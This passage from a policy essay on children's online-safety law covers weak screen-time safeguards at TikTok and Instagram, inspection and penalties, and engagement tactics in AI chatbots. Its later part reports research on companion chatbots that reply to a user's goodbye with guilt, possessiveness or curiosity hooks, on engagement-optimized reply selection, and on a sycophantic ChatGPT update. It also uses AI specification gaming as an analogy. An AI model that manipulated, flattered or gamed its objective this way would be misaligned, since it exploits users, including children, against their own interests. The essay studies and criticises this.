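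YouTube promised $100 million over three years for new children's videos (PBS, *How YouTube is tweaking what its kid viewers see*), but output still fell. The campaign group Fairplay replies in *What Changes at YouTube Mean For Kids* that YouTube had been profiting from illegal use of children's data. This is a good answer to creators who want the old revenue back, but it doesn't help a child whose favourite science channel has closed. A legislature could reasonably pay for such channels from public funds.

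The second change came in 2019, when Google banned targeted advertising in children's games, but not in other apps, on Google Play, its app store for Android phones (Technical University of Munich, 2023). Kircher and Foerderer (2024), in *Ban Targeted Advertising?*, used this difference to study how the ban affected developers. The range of apps shrank, and start-ups suffered most, according to Platform Papers' *Effects of Banning Targeted Advertising*. Kircher advised companies to find out which functions users would pay for. Charging for those functions may keep some games available, but only to children whose parents will pay.

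These results don't apply directly to limits on feeds. Both changes reduced what a creator or developer could earn from each viewer, while California's SB 976 restricts how a platform selects videos but not its advertising. Both changes also applied to products for children, so a creator could avoid them by making videos for another audience. Under SB 976 and the UK Code, protection depends on the viewer's age. A video for adults also loses personalization when a child watches it, so a creator has much less to gain by no longer making videos for children.

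## Complying without the intended effect

A company can add a safeguard for children, announce it truthfully and lose almost no viewing time. It may have done its best and misjudged what works, or it may have rejected a stronger version because children would have watched less. An outsider usually can't tell which without seeing the company's internal tests, some of which have become public through lawsuits against TikTok and Meta.

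### What counts as evasion

Suppose a law requires every video app to remind under-18s to stop after an hour. A company evades the law if it presents a reminder as meeting the requirement, the reminder barely changes how long children watch, and the company rejected a more effective reminder because it would have reduced viewing time. For example, a company that tests ten reminders and ships the one children dismiss fastest is evading the law, even though it complies with the wording.

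If the company instead ships the reminder that worked best in its tests, and children learn to ignore it within a month, the company has failed in good faith. Minimal compliance isn't evasion either. Nebraska's legislature asked for switches that let minors turn features off, so a company that provides only a visible, working switch has complied. A company that challenges SB 976 in court also isn't evading it, because it is objecting openly.

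Evasion in this sense is specification gaming by a company. The company ships the weak reminder because it preserves more watch time, just as the boat-racing agent circled the lagoon because circling scored more points. Most of the documented cases involve safeguards that companies introduced voluntarily, so the companies were often satisfying the wording of their own announcements. These cases still give a good idea of what a company might do if a law required the same safeguard.

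### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

In March 2023 TikTok announced a daily limit of 60 minutes for users under 18. A teenager who reached the limit could enter a passcode and keep using the app. This would satisfy a law that required "a default daily limit of one hour" and didn't specify what happens after the hour.

Kentucky sued TikTok in October 2024, and journalists read passages of the complaint that TikTok had wanted to keep secret. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that TikTok tested the prompt and found that teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* gives the same figures. Both reports rely on the complaint, so they confirm what Kentucky alleged but not that the experiment was sound.

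Average use fell by 1.4 percent. If the limit had stopped every teenager at 60 minutes, the average would have been at most 60, a fall of at least 48.5 minutes. The prompt produced about 3 percent of that reduction.

According to ABC News's account of the complaint, TikTok had three measures of success for the prompt. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and none was reducing teenagers' screen time. Kentucky also alleged that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the prompt cut teenagers' use by more than 10 percent, or about 11 minutes a day. Manila Bulletin (2024) reports that an executive, Zhu Wenjia, approved the prompt only if its effect on "core metrics" was minimal. TikTok apparently treated teenagers' viewing time as a guardrail metric, meaning one that a product change should not substantially reduce.

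TikTok replied that the complaint picked out misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context. It also said that it had introduced default time limits voluntarily, and it could indeed have done nothing. An average can also hide a real benefit. If 5 percent of teenagers responded to the prompt by watching half an hour less, average use would fall by exactly a minute and a half. But TikTok had the data to show this, and it didn't explain in its reply why a larger fall in use would have been a reason to revisit the design.

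The European Commission also criticized the "limited friction" of TikTok's time tools in its preliminary findings of February 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". By then TikTok had added a second prompt for teenagers who opt out of the 60-minute default. If they then spend more than 100 minutes on the app in a day, they get a message asking them to set a limit, according to its guide for parents (TikTok, 2025). The Journal reported that 7 percent of children aged 12 to 15 were spending four to five hours a day on TikTok.

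An inspector who checked only whether a default limit existed would have passed TikTok's prompt.

### A reminder that teenagers had to switch on

In December 2021, Instagram launched Take a Break, a feature that suggests a pause once a user has been in the app for a set time. At first it worked only for users who had switched it on. George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's well-being team in 2022 and early 2023, told an Oakland jury in August 2026 that fewer than 0.165 percent of teenage users had switched it on and then taken the break, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default* (2026). An internal document in the same trial put the share of teenagers using the feature at 1.8 percent at one point, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). The higher figure may include teenagers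 who saw the reminder and ignored it.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, publicly wrote in 2021 that more than 90 percent of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. This is consistent with the internal figures. If 2,000 of 100,000 teenagers turn the reminder on and 1,800 keep it, Meta can report 90 percent even though 98,200 have no reminder. Mosseri confirmed in court that Meta had never disclosed how few used the reminders.

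Volichenko's team wanted the reminder on by default. According to MLex (2026), they thought Meta would never agree to this for all teenagers, so they proposed it only for those joining Instagram at 13, but leadership refused even that. Volichenko testified that "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable" (Ortutay, 2026). Those metrics were how long and how often people use Meta's products.

Meta's lawyer, Brian Stekloff, pointed out that even a tiny share of Instagram's teenagers is hundreds of thousands of people, and Volichenko agreed. When Stekloff asked whether the company's announcement had been a sham, Volichenko said it was accurate and that the team had met its goal, but that the goal wasn't ambitious enough. This testimony is evidence that the feature was not entirely a pretence.

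Mosseri's own defence, that "most teens didn't want it" (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), was weaker, because most teenagers had never heard of Take a Break and so couldn't have turned it down. Another internal document put the share who had heard of it at 33 percent.

Meta made the reminder a default for teenagers in late 2024, a year after the states sued. Teenagers no longer had to find it, but they can still press "snooze" and go back to the feed. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta who testified for the states, called the feature "designed to fail" and compared the original version to an airbag that the driver has to switch on for every trip. A feature that users must switch on can pass any test that begins with the tester switching it on, even though few real users do so.

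### Firm limits only for some families

YouTube and TikTok also let children snooze break reminders. When researchers criticized this in 2026, Meta and YouTube answered that children can't dismiss time limits set through parental controls (Duffy, *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working*). So both companies have already built a limit that works, but they give it only to children whose parents set it up.

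Parents may not manage to set up parental controls. The European Commission objected that TikTok's take extra time and skill to set up, and leaked Meta figures suggested that parents had adjusted settings for fewer than 1% of teenagers on Instagram. Meta has nevertheless promoted parental supervision as an alternative to stricter laws. Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Meta's Global Playbook for Fighting Child Safety Laws* (2026) describes an "Instagram Safety Camp" Meta held for parent influencers in Sydney in July 2025, five months before Australia's minimum age took effect. Meta's head of child safety told them that supervision tools protect children better than bans.

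Parents know their own children better than a company does, and SB 976, like TikTok's controls, leaves the final decision to them. But if a parent does nothing, a child keeps the protection under SB 976 and gets only the prompt on TikTok. ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that the two-hour limit in Meta's settlement works the same way as SB 976.

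A company can report that a strict time limit is available to every family, which leaves parents responsible for the children who don't have one. A software agent would be gaming its specification in much the same way if it marked a bug as fixed once it had assigned the bug to a colleague.

### Engagement through a feature the rule doesn't name

A company that has to remove infinite scroll might recover the viewing time with another feature, such as the "next" button in the earlier example. Such a substitution is hard to document because the replacement looks like any other new feature, and outsiders would need internal records to learn why the company introduced it.

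The closest documented case concerns search. The four largest platforms for teenagers all say they block children's searches for dangerous content. But Duffy reports that when researchers using a child's account began typing "eating disorder" into Instagram, the app suggested deliberate misspellings that could get round the block. TikTok suggested "how to pretend to eat your food" to a child's account that had searched for material on disordered eating. The companies had restricted searches, but their suggestions still led to the same material.

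Nobody has shown that either company intended this, so it doesn't meet the definition of evasion. A system that suggests popular searches could learn the misspellings from users who had already used them to get past the block. If so, this is specification gaming by the software, which is a harder problem than a manager's dishonesty. TikTok said that its review had found its teen safety features "working as intended".

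A company can also offer a substitute openly. In December 2026, as one of the first changes under Meta's settlement, Instagram announced that American teenagers would be able to choose a feed containing only accounts they follow, with the newest posts first. But teenagers who choose it can still open the feed that the algorithm selects, according to *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta said so publicly, so this is minimal compliance at worst. A teenager might spend ten minutes on the new feed and then fifty on the other, so evaluations of the change should measure total time in the app.

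### Testing Instagram's protections from outside

Outsiders can test many safeguards by opening an account with a teenager's birth date. Béjar did this in March 2025, and Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University, checked his results in June and July. The resulting report, Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), rates 47 of Instagram's 53 safety tools red, yellow or green. According to Molly Rose Foundation's *Instagram Teen Accounts fail to protect children*, 64 percent of these tools (about 30) were ineffective and 17 percent (about 8) worked as Meta described, which leaves about 9 in between.

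Meta said the report misrepresented its efforts, according to The Independent. The testers were not neutral. Béjar campaigns for stricter rules, and the report's backers included two groups founded by parents who allege that harmful content on Instagram contributed to their children's deaths, as Daily Sabah notes. This is a reason to check the borderline ratings, but anyone with a test account can repeat the tests, as the university group did.

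In 2026, researchers from the same two universities ran a wider test of 86 features on four platforms, using accounts for children and for adults aged 25 or older. To pass, a feature had to work as the company had described, and a child had to be able to find and use it. It also had to keep working when an ordinary teenager tried to get round it.

| Platform | Features tested | Failed | Share that failed |
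|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Instagram | 29 | 19 | 66% |
| YouTube | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| TikTok | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| Total | 86 | 51 | 59% |

The table uses the failure rates Duffy reported. Northeastern Global News' *Most social media child safety features fail the test* lists 20 failures for Instagram and 10 for YouTube, but its figures for the four platforms add up to 50, not the 51 it gives as the total. Of the 51 features that failed, 34 were broken, and 12 of those were also hard to find in the settings. Another 8 worked but were hard to find, and the researchers couldn't trigger the remaining 9. Only one in three of the tools against compulsive use passed.

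Instagram's failure rate was almost the same as in 2025, but the researchers tested fewer of its tools and used different criteria, so the similar rates don't show that nothing had changed. They also left out parental controls, which the companies consider an important part of their protection.

Meta called the 2026 report "fundamentally flawed", and some of its objections are good. For example, the researchers never saw a warning screen for sensitive content, and Meta replied that their feeds may not have contained any such content. Its defense of Instagram's bullying prompt is weaker. Instagram advertises that the prompt asks users to reconsider a bullying comment, but it didn't appear when one test account insulted another. Instagram said the prompt isn't meant to appear when the two users follow each other. That may be the intended design, but children are often bullied by classmates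 who follow them.

Meta also said that teenagers with the new accounts now see less sensitive content and spend less time on Instagram at night. Results like these matter more than the number of features that work. Meta could settle much of the argument by giving outside researchers the data behind its claims.

### What Meta's staff knew

The Oakland trial ended in a settlement, so the jury never decided how Meta had treated its own research. The evidence in the documents is mixed. Staff wrote in a 2023 document, quoted by MLex (2026), that Instagram relied mainly on opt-in tools "to minimize harm to the ecosystem", and that this approach had been ineffective at reducing problematic use. Volichenko had already measured how few teenagers used Take a Break. He testified that his manager told him not to worry about the low use, because the team existed partly to protect the company against coming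 lawsuits.

Another document that MLex quotes says that Meta sometimes accepts a fine instead of complying with regulators, and sometimes complies "in the most minimal or literal way possible". It listed Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, as lead author, but he testified that he couldn't remember writing it. The quoted passage doesn't name a law, so it is evidence of a general attitude and not of how Meta treated any particular rule.

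The states' evidence of suppression came mainly from an internal chat from July 2023. Instagram's well-being staff were preparing slides for Mosseri, and company lawyers were removing figures from them, including one showing that teenagers saw eating-disorder content at 2.5 times the rate of adults. An employee passed on a lawyer's instruction that the slides should leave "no litigation exposure risk" for Mosseri and another executive. Meta had withheld parts of the chat as confidential legal advice, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the lawyers had been giving business advice and let the jury see the chat.

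Fogu replied that the team had moved the figures to later in the presentation, and that the meeting led to Teen Accounts, the default protections Instagram introduced in 2024. Mosseri said he hadn't known about the chat and had never encouraged anyone to bring him less information. He believed lawyers reviewed such material to make sure it was accurate.

Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, made more serious allegations. He told a Tennessee jury in August 2026 that the company had asked him to delete data from surveys of families about child sexual exploitation, according to MLex (2026). Gonzalez Rogers said that in Oakland Sattizahn could testify only about specific instances, because he hadn't been senior enough to describe practice across the company.

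Meta clearly ignored some of its research, at least for a time. It knew in 2022 that almost no teenagers used the break reminder, but waited until late 2024 to make the reminder a default. The evidence that it suppressed research is weaker, because Fogu's account of the slides may be right. But when a company's lawyers decide what its executives see about children's safety, the executives are less likely to act.

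TikTok may have had a similar problem. In November 2026 the European Commission issued further preliminary findings, this time about "rabbit holes" of videos on subjects such as sadness and self-harm. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports the Commission's view that TikTok had identified some of the issues in its risk assessments but hadn't analysed them properly.

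### Weakening a safeguard without deciding to

A company can end up with a weak safeguard even if everyone working on it wants it to work. Suppose teenagers spend an average of 100 minutes a day on an app, and the company rejects any change that lowers this by more than 2 percent. A well-being team tests four reminders.

| Reminder | Fall in viewing (minutes a day) | Passes the company's test? |
|---|---|---|
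| Banner that fades after three seconds | 0.3 | Yes |
| Full-screen message with a snooze button | 1.5 | Yes |
| Full-screen message with a thirty-second wait | 6 | No |
| Lock that only a parent can lift | 30 | No |

The team ships the message with the snooze button, the better of the two that pass. It is a weak reminder, though nobody asked for one, because the 2 percent rule has removed all the strong ones.

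The process continues after launch. Suppose the company relaxes its rule and ships the thirty-second wait, which cuts viewing by six minutes a day. Other teams then test the wording, the colours and what plays after the wait, and the company keeps whatever raises viewing time. No single test would look like an attempt to weaken the safeguard, but if each of ten such changes recovers a tenth of the viewing time still lost, the reminder ends up cutting viewing by only about two minutes a day (6 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 2.1).

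TikTok and Instagram seem to have applied a filter of this kind, though people there set it knowingly. Volichenko explained that if a safety feature lowered the core metrics, several levels of leadership would have to report the fall to their superiors and explain it. OPB's *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026) reports that the states opened their case with a 2016 email describing Instagram's "overall company goal" as "teen time spent". The email was ten years old when the trial began, but a manager at a company with that goal has an obvious reason to prefer the reminder with the snooze button.

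Some concern for lost viewing is legitimate, because a reminder doesn't protect teenagers if it annoys them so much that they move to an app with no protections. A company could defend a threshold like TikTok's 10 percent this way, but it would need evidence that teenagers were moving to other apps rather than going to bed.

Intent matters for blame. California's design code set a maximum penalty three times as high for intentional violations as for negligent ones, and the Oakland case depended on whether Meta had misled people. Intent matters much less to a child who presses "snooze" at one in the morning, and it is a poor basis for a rule. If a law prohibited only deliberate weakening, the company in the example would not have broken it, and the regulator would have to search ten harmless-looking tests for evidence of intent.

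A legislature could instead forbid companies to reject a safeguard for minors merely because it reduces their viewing time. The company in the example could still reject the parental lock if it cut teenagers off from friends who needed them, but it would have to give that reason and support it. The rule would also have to cover later changes, or the ten small tests would still undo the reminder.

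## Inspection and penalties

Anyone using a product can spot some breaches of children's design laws, but others leave traces only in the company's records. For example, a rule against rejecting safeguards because they would reduce viewing time does little unless outsiders can find out which ones the company rejected and why.

### Ways of finding a breach

The cheapest way to inspect a platform is to open an account with a child's birth date. The tester can then check whether the profile starts out private, whether autoplay is on, and whether the app sends a notification at midnight. This works less well if the platform also infers age from behaviour, since an adult tester may not behave like a child.

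Test accounts can also give some evidence about the data a feed uses. Suppose a researcher opens two accounts with the same age and settings, and watches only dieting videos on one for a week. If that account's feed fills up with dieting videos and the other's doesn't, the app is almost certainly using viewing history. If the two feeds stay alike, the researcher has learned less, because the app may use history in ways the test didn't trigger. A company could also detect test accounts and treat them better, much as Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests.

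An inspector can't determine a recommender's objective from a test account. In the toy example, the app may show the child clip A because it predicts that she will watch it for four minutes or that she will be glad she saw it, and her feed looks the same either way. To tell the difference, the inspector needs the scoring formula, or at least the scores of the clips the app didn't show.

Regulators can demand such records, but companies can appeal. TikTok challenged the ICO's demand for documents about its recommender, arguing that it concerned data used for "artistic, academic, literary and journalistic purposes", according to the ICO's December 2025 update. British law gives those purposes special protection. In the same campaign, the ICO assessed the privacy settings of 32 platforms.

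Companies can also report on themselves. Ofcom (2026) announced in October that X had submitted the first of its quarterly reports on how it handles users' complaints about suspected hate and terror content. A similar report could give the share of minors using an app after midnight, though the regulator would need a way to check the figure. In the EU, approved researchers can request internal data from the largest platforms, which they could use to measure outcomes such as minors' late-night use. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

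Whistleblowers and lawsuits have revealed the most about companies' objectives. Without them, the public probably wouldn't know that TikTok planned to revisit a screen-time prompt if the prompt reduced teenagers' use by more than 10 percent. But this evidence comes late. Instagram launched its break reminder in 2021, and in 2026 a jury heard how few teenagers used it.

| Method | Defaults, features and caps | Data a feed uses | Outcomes such as late-night use | Objective |
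|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Company reports | On the company's word | On the company's word | On the company's word | On the company's word |
| Researchers' access to data | Partly | Partly | Yes | Rarely |
| Regulators' audits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company hands over the records |
| Whistleblowers and lawsuits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but often years later |

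### The ICO's fines

The ICO's fines over children's data have been for missing age checks and paperwork. In September 2022 the ICO warned TikTok of a possible £27 million fine (Dawn, *UK eyes big TikTok fine over child privacy lapse*, 2022). In 2023 it fined TikTok £12.7 million for letting under-13s use the app and mishandling their data between May 2018 and July 2020.

TikTok appealed, again citing artistic purposes. It argued that the ICO should first have obtained a court's permission, according to the Upper Tribunal's *TikTok -v- Information Commissioner* (2026). *TikTok loses court battle over £12.7m child privacy fine* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that the company lost in August 2026. In September it agreed to pay, more than six years after the end of the period the fine covered. The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026) leaves unclear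 whether TikTok also dropped its appeal over the recommender documents.

On 5 February 2026 the ICO fined MediaLab, the owner of the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590. Imgur had already stopped serving British users, but that didn't excuse earlier breaches. On 24 February the ICO fined Reddit £14.47 million. Reddit's terms barred under-13s, but until July 2025 it had no measures to check users' ages, according to the ICO's *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children’s privacy failures* (2026). It also hadn't assessed the risks to children before January 2025, although it allowed teenagers to use the site. A regulator can establish that kind of breach by asking for the risk assessment.

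The ICO lowered Reddit's fine from £17.6 million to £14.47 million after hearing from the company (MLex, *Reddit's £14.5m UK privacy fine was cut by almost a fifth*, 2026). Reddit appealed in April, and a hearing was listed for March 2027, but it withdrew the appeal in December 2026, so the fine is final (Wraight, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*, 2026). Reddit still disagrees with the decision.

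### Ofcom's unpaid fines

Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, has greater powers but more trouble collecting fines. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Ofcom, 2026). According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2026), Ofcom had opened investigations into 94 sites by early March 2026 and issued eight fines worth £2 million in total. Companies had paid one of the fines, and most of the others weren't yet due.

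By October, recent deadlines were a less convincing excuse for unpaid fines. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that companies had paid two of eleven fines, according to a report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Four of the sites had blocked British users, and three were still running unchanged.

*Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement* (Antoniou, 2026) reports that the largest fine up to February 2026 was £1.35 million, against 8579 LLC, a pornography provider. Some fines are much smaller. DLA Piper's *Online Safety Act* (2025) reports that one provider was fined £20,000, plus £100 a day, for ignoring requests for information. A year of the daily penalty would add only £36,500, which might be less than the cost of answering the requests.

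Ofcom's main difficulty is that many of these companies have no assets in Britain. It can ask a court to block a site or cut off its British income. But it can't get such an order merely because a company hasn't paid a penalty, if the site has since complied or blocked British users. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) asks Parliament to change this.

Enforcement can succeed even when a fine goes unpaid. Ofcom officials said that the pornography company AVS had introduced effective age checks but not paid its fine, LBC reported. In September 2026 another provider brought in age checks as Ofcom (2026) fined it £730,000. For a child who would otherwise have reached the site, the check matters more than the payment. But these cases concern pornography and unanswered letters, so they show little about whether Ofcom could make a large platform change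 its feed.

### American cases and company revenue

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces COPPA. In December 2022 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $275 million in a COPPA case that also covered voice and text chat, which Epic had switched on by default for children. In September 2025 Disney agreed to pay $10 million over YouTube videos it hadn't labelled as made for kids. The commission referred a case against TikTok to the Justice Department, which sued in 2024. In August 2026 TikTok and its owner ByteDance agreed to pay $400 million (Constantin, 2026, *TikTok will pay $400mn over children's privacy*). Ireland had fined TikTok €345 million in 2023, partly for making children's accounts public by default.

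Here are four of these penalties next to annual revenue. ByteDance is a private company, so its figure comes from press reports.

| Penalty | Annual revenue | Time to earn the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, UK, £14.47 million | $1.3 billion (2024) | 5 days |
| TikTok, US, $400 million | $155 billion (ByteDance, 2024) | 23 hours |
| TikTok, UK, £12.7 million | $155 billion (ByteDance, 2024) | 1 hour |
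| Disney, US, $10 million | $94 billion (fiscal 2025) | 1 hour |

To judge whether a penalty deters, one has to compare it with the gain from the breach. The table shows that the companies could easily afford their penalties, but not how much they gained by breaking the law. Reddit may well have earned less than £14 million from British under-13s, in which case it would have done better to check ages from the start.

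### When a penalty deters

Let p be the chance that a regulator detects and proves a breach, F the penalty, and G the company's gain from the breach. A company that cares only about money will comply if:

p × F > G

A penalty equal to the gain from a breach deters companies only if detection is certain. If a breach earns $50 million and one offending company in ten gets caught, the penalty has to exceed $500 million to deter it.

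California's maximum penalties are $2,500 per child for a negligent breach and $7,500 for an intentional one, so a breach affecting one million children could cost a company $2.5 billion or $7.5 billion. Suppose a company earns an extra $20 per child, or $20 million in total, by leaving a million children's profiles public. Complying would be more profitable if the chance of paying the maximum penalty exceeded 0.8 percent for negligence (20 million ÷ 2.5 billion) or 0.27 percent for an intentional breach.

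The gain and the penalty both grow in proportion to the number of children, so the same 0.8 percent applies to an app with ten thousand children and one with ten million. Scaling the penalty this way is an advantage over a fixed ceiling such as the ICO's £17.5 million, which would do little to deter a very large company without the alternative ceiling of 4 percent of turnover.

But $2,500 is a maximum, and courts may award far less. TikTok had an estimated 1.4 to 1.75 million users under 13 in Britain, so its £12.7 million fine came to between £7 and £9 a child. If a California court awarded $10 a child, the company in the example would pay $10 million and keep the other $10 million, even if it were certain to get caught.

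Delay also weakens penalties. If a company can earn 8 percent a year on its money, a fine paid after six years costs it about 63 percent as much as the same fine paid immediately. The company's gain may also keep growing until the regulator acts. And p has to include the chance that the regulator collects the fine, which may be close to zero for some of the overseas sites Ofcom has fined.

The formula leaves out reputational damage and legal costs, which can add to the deterrent. In its interim review, the ICO reported that one of the three platforms it interviewed said the risk of enforcement had influenced a change it made. The ICO had no evidence yet of such an effect on companies outside its campaign.

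### The 90-day right to cure

California's statute originally let companies avoid penalties by fixing a breach within 90 days of the Attorney General's notice, but only if they were in substantial compliance with the duty to assess risks.

Let c be the chance that a company fixes the breach in time. The condition becomes:

p × (1 − c) × F > G

An engineer can change a default in minutes, so c is high. If c is 99 percent, the expected penalty after detection falls from $2.5 billion to $25 million. The company with $20 million to gain then has a reason to comply only if its chance of detection exceeds 80 percent, a hundred times the earlier figure. If it earns the $20 million every year and receives notice after two years, it keeps $40 million, plus nearly $5 million more if it uses the full 90 days.

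Still, there are good reasons for a cure period. A warning letter costs much less than a lawsuit, and a small company may have misread the law. Requiring companies to give back their profits from a breach would reduce the incentive to wait for a warning before complying, but not remove it, because companies that aren't caught would keep their profits. A legislature could instead offer the cure only for a first breach of a standard whose meaning is in doubt, and not for a clear breach, such as making children's profiles public when the law requires them to be private.

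The courts' decision to block the cure provision could still endanger the rest of the code. The trial judge thought the legislature might not have passed the law without a cure period, since the bill passed only after lawmakers added one. The Ninth Circuit was less convinced, because lawmakers made other substantial changes at the same time. It sent the question back to the trial court in March 2026.

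### Testing before launch

Fines come after the harm, so a legislature might prefer to have products tested before children use them. Carmakers in the EU need approval before they sell a new model. A law could similarly require a video platform to test a new feature on a small group, measure late-night use among minors, and show the result to an independent auditor before releasing the feature to everyone. Large platforms already run such experiments, so the main change would be what they measure and who sees the results.

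In Britain, the ICO has approved voluntary certification schemes that let companies show they comply with the Children's Code. It also planned to assess Tribela, a social media platform for children, through its "sandbox", a voluntary programme in which companies develop products under the regulator's supervision. But a company with a doubtful product can choose not to take part in a voluntary scheme.

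Cost is a serious objection to making tests compulsory. A $50,000 audit works out to half a cent per young user for a platform with ten million of them, but $10 each for a forum with 5,000. Large firms could absorb the expense and might welcome it, since it would keep out competitors. Exempting small services would solve most of the problem. The EU already reserves its strictest duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, though a threshold that high would miss many apps popular with children.

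Companies also change their products constantly, and a three-month wait for each change would delay safety improvements. A law could require tests only for features likely to affect how long or how late children use the app, and let companies release safety fixes immediately. There would be disputes over which features qualify, but a company whose own experiment shows a rise in late-night use could hardly argue that its feature doesn't.

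A certificate describes the product only on the day of the test. A recommender keeps learning from new data, and a two-week trial can't detect a habit that takes six months to form. Testing before launch is therefore most useful for defaults and features, which stay the same until someone changes them. For the recommender, an auditor would have to repeat the measurements after launch, with the power to see its objective and the company's own experiments, the kind of access TikTok went to court to prevent.

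## The same limits applied to AI chatbots

Unlike a recommender, which chooses among existing clips, a chatbot writes its own replies. A companion chatbot, which plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character, can keep a child on the app without autoplay or infinite scroll by ending every message with a question or writing that it will be lonely when the child leaves. A list of banned screen features doesn't cover these tactics, so legislators have begun to limit what chatbots may say to children.

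### Optimizing a conversation

Chai, a companion app, has published a method for doing this. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Robert Irvine and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. The chatbot wrote several candidate replies at each turn, and the app sent the one with the highest score:

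reply = the candidate r with the highest p(user keeps talking | conversation so far, r)

The scoring model picks the replies most likely to keep users talking, much as a feed ranks clips. In A/B tests, this method lengthened conversations by up to 70 percent. If lonely-sounding replies keep users talking, the model will pick them, even if nobody told the chatbot to sound lonely.

A general-purpose chatbot can drift the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company had begun to train partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update's A/B test results had looked good, although some of OpenAI's testers thought the model seemed slightly off.

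### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in about 12 to 23 percent of conversations in three collections, and in more than half of the longest ones. A chatbot's operator can see from a goodbye exactly when a user wants to stop, which a video app's operator has to guess.

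The researchers then tested six popular companion apps 200 times each. In each test, a language model played the user for four exchanges before sending a goodbye from a fixed list, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. PolyBuzz replied with emotional manipulation 59 percent of the time, Talkie 57 percent, Replika 31 percent, Character.ai 26.5 percent and Chai 13.5 percent. Flourish, a wellness app, never did.

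The audit can't show why the apps behave this way. Users write many of the characters on these services, so some of the possessive lines may come from users. Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that used manipulation, even though it had published a method for optimizing engagement. But Flourish's result suggests that a company can avoid the behaviour.

In an experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and got one of six replies at random. They could then leave or keep chatting. They stayed for an average of 16 seconds after an ordinary farewell and 98 seconds after "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Curiosity, not enjoyment, helped explain the difference. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply, and in three quarters of them the user had repeated that they wanted to leave.

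The participants were paid adults talking to a chatbot that was new to them. A child who has confided in the same character for months could well find it harder to leave.

### Banning the words

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, does little about any of this. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, according to ETO AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*. An early draft went much further, requiring reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. That requirement came close to limiting the objective itself, but the legislature dropped it, much as the ICO had dropped its advice against nudges that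 extend children's use.

Washington State's HB 2225, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the version the House passed, lists eight such techniques, including prompts to return for companionship and excessive praise. One clause bars a chatbot from simulating "emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a user wants to leave. Oregon has a similar law, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

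The replies in the experiment make a good test of that clause.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average stay afterwards | Does Washington's goodbye clause cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | No |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | Yes |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | Unclear |
| A complaint at getting no answer | 55 seconds | Unclear |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | Unclear |
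| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | Probably not |

The clause most clearly covers the weakest of the five tactics and probably misses the strongest, because curiosity isn't on the list. If a company trained its chatbot to avoid the listed emotions and then optimized for how long people stay after saying goodbye, the chatbot would probably end up using the curiosity hook. That hook also annoyed people least, and only 4 percent of those who kept talking after it reacted negatively, compared with 33 percent after the chatbot pretended to grab them. The hook would replace the listed tactics much as a "next" button replaces infinite scroll.

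A regulator could still use another clause, which covers statements "designed to discourage taking breaks". The company might answer that nobody designed the sentence because the model learned it. California's newer law avoids that argument by covering any reply that discourages a break, whether or not someone designed it to.

A rule about what the reply does would be better still. For example, it could limit the chatbot to one farewell, with no question or further offer, after a child says goodbye. China's internet regulator proposed something similar in December 2025, in draft measures that would require emotional companion services to stop promptly when a user asks to leave.

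Other items on these lists are hard to turn into tests. The Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) argues that vague terms make compliance "a guessing game". This criticism is fair for "excessive praise", which is as vague as "materially detrimental" was in California's design code, but much less fair for the ban on claiming to be human, because an engineer can test compliance in an afternoon.

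### California's wider law

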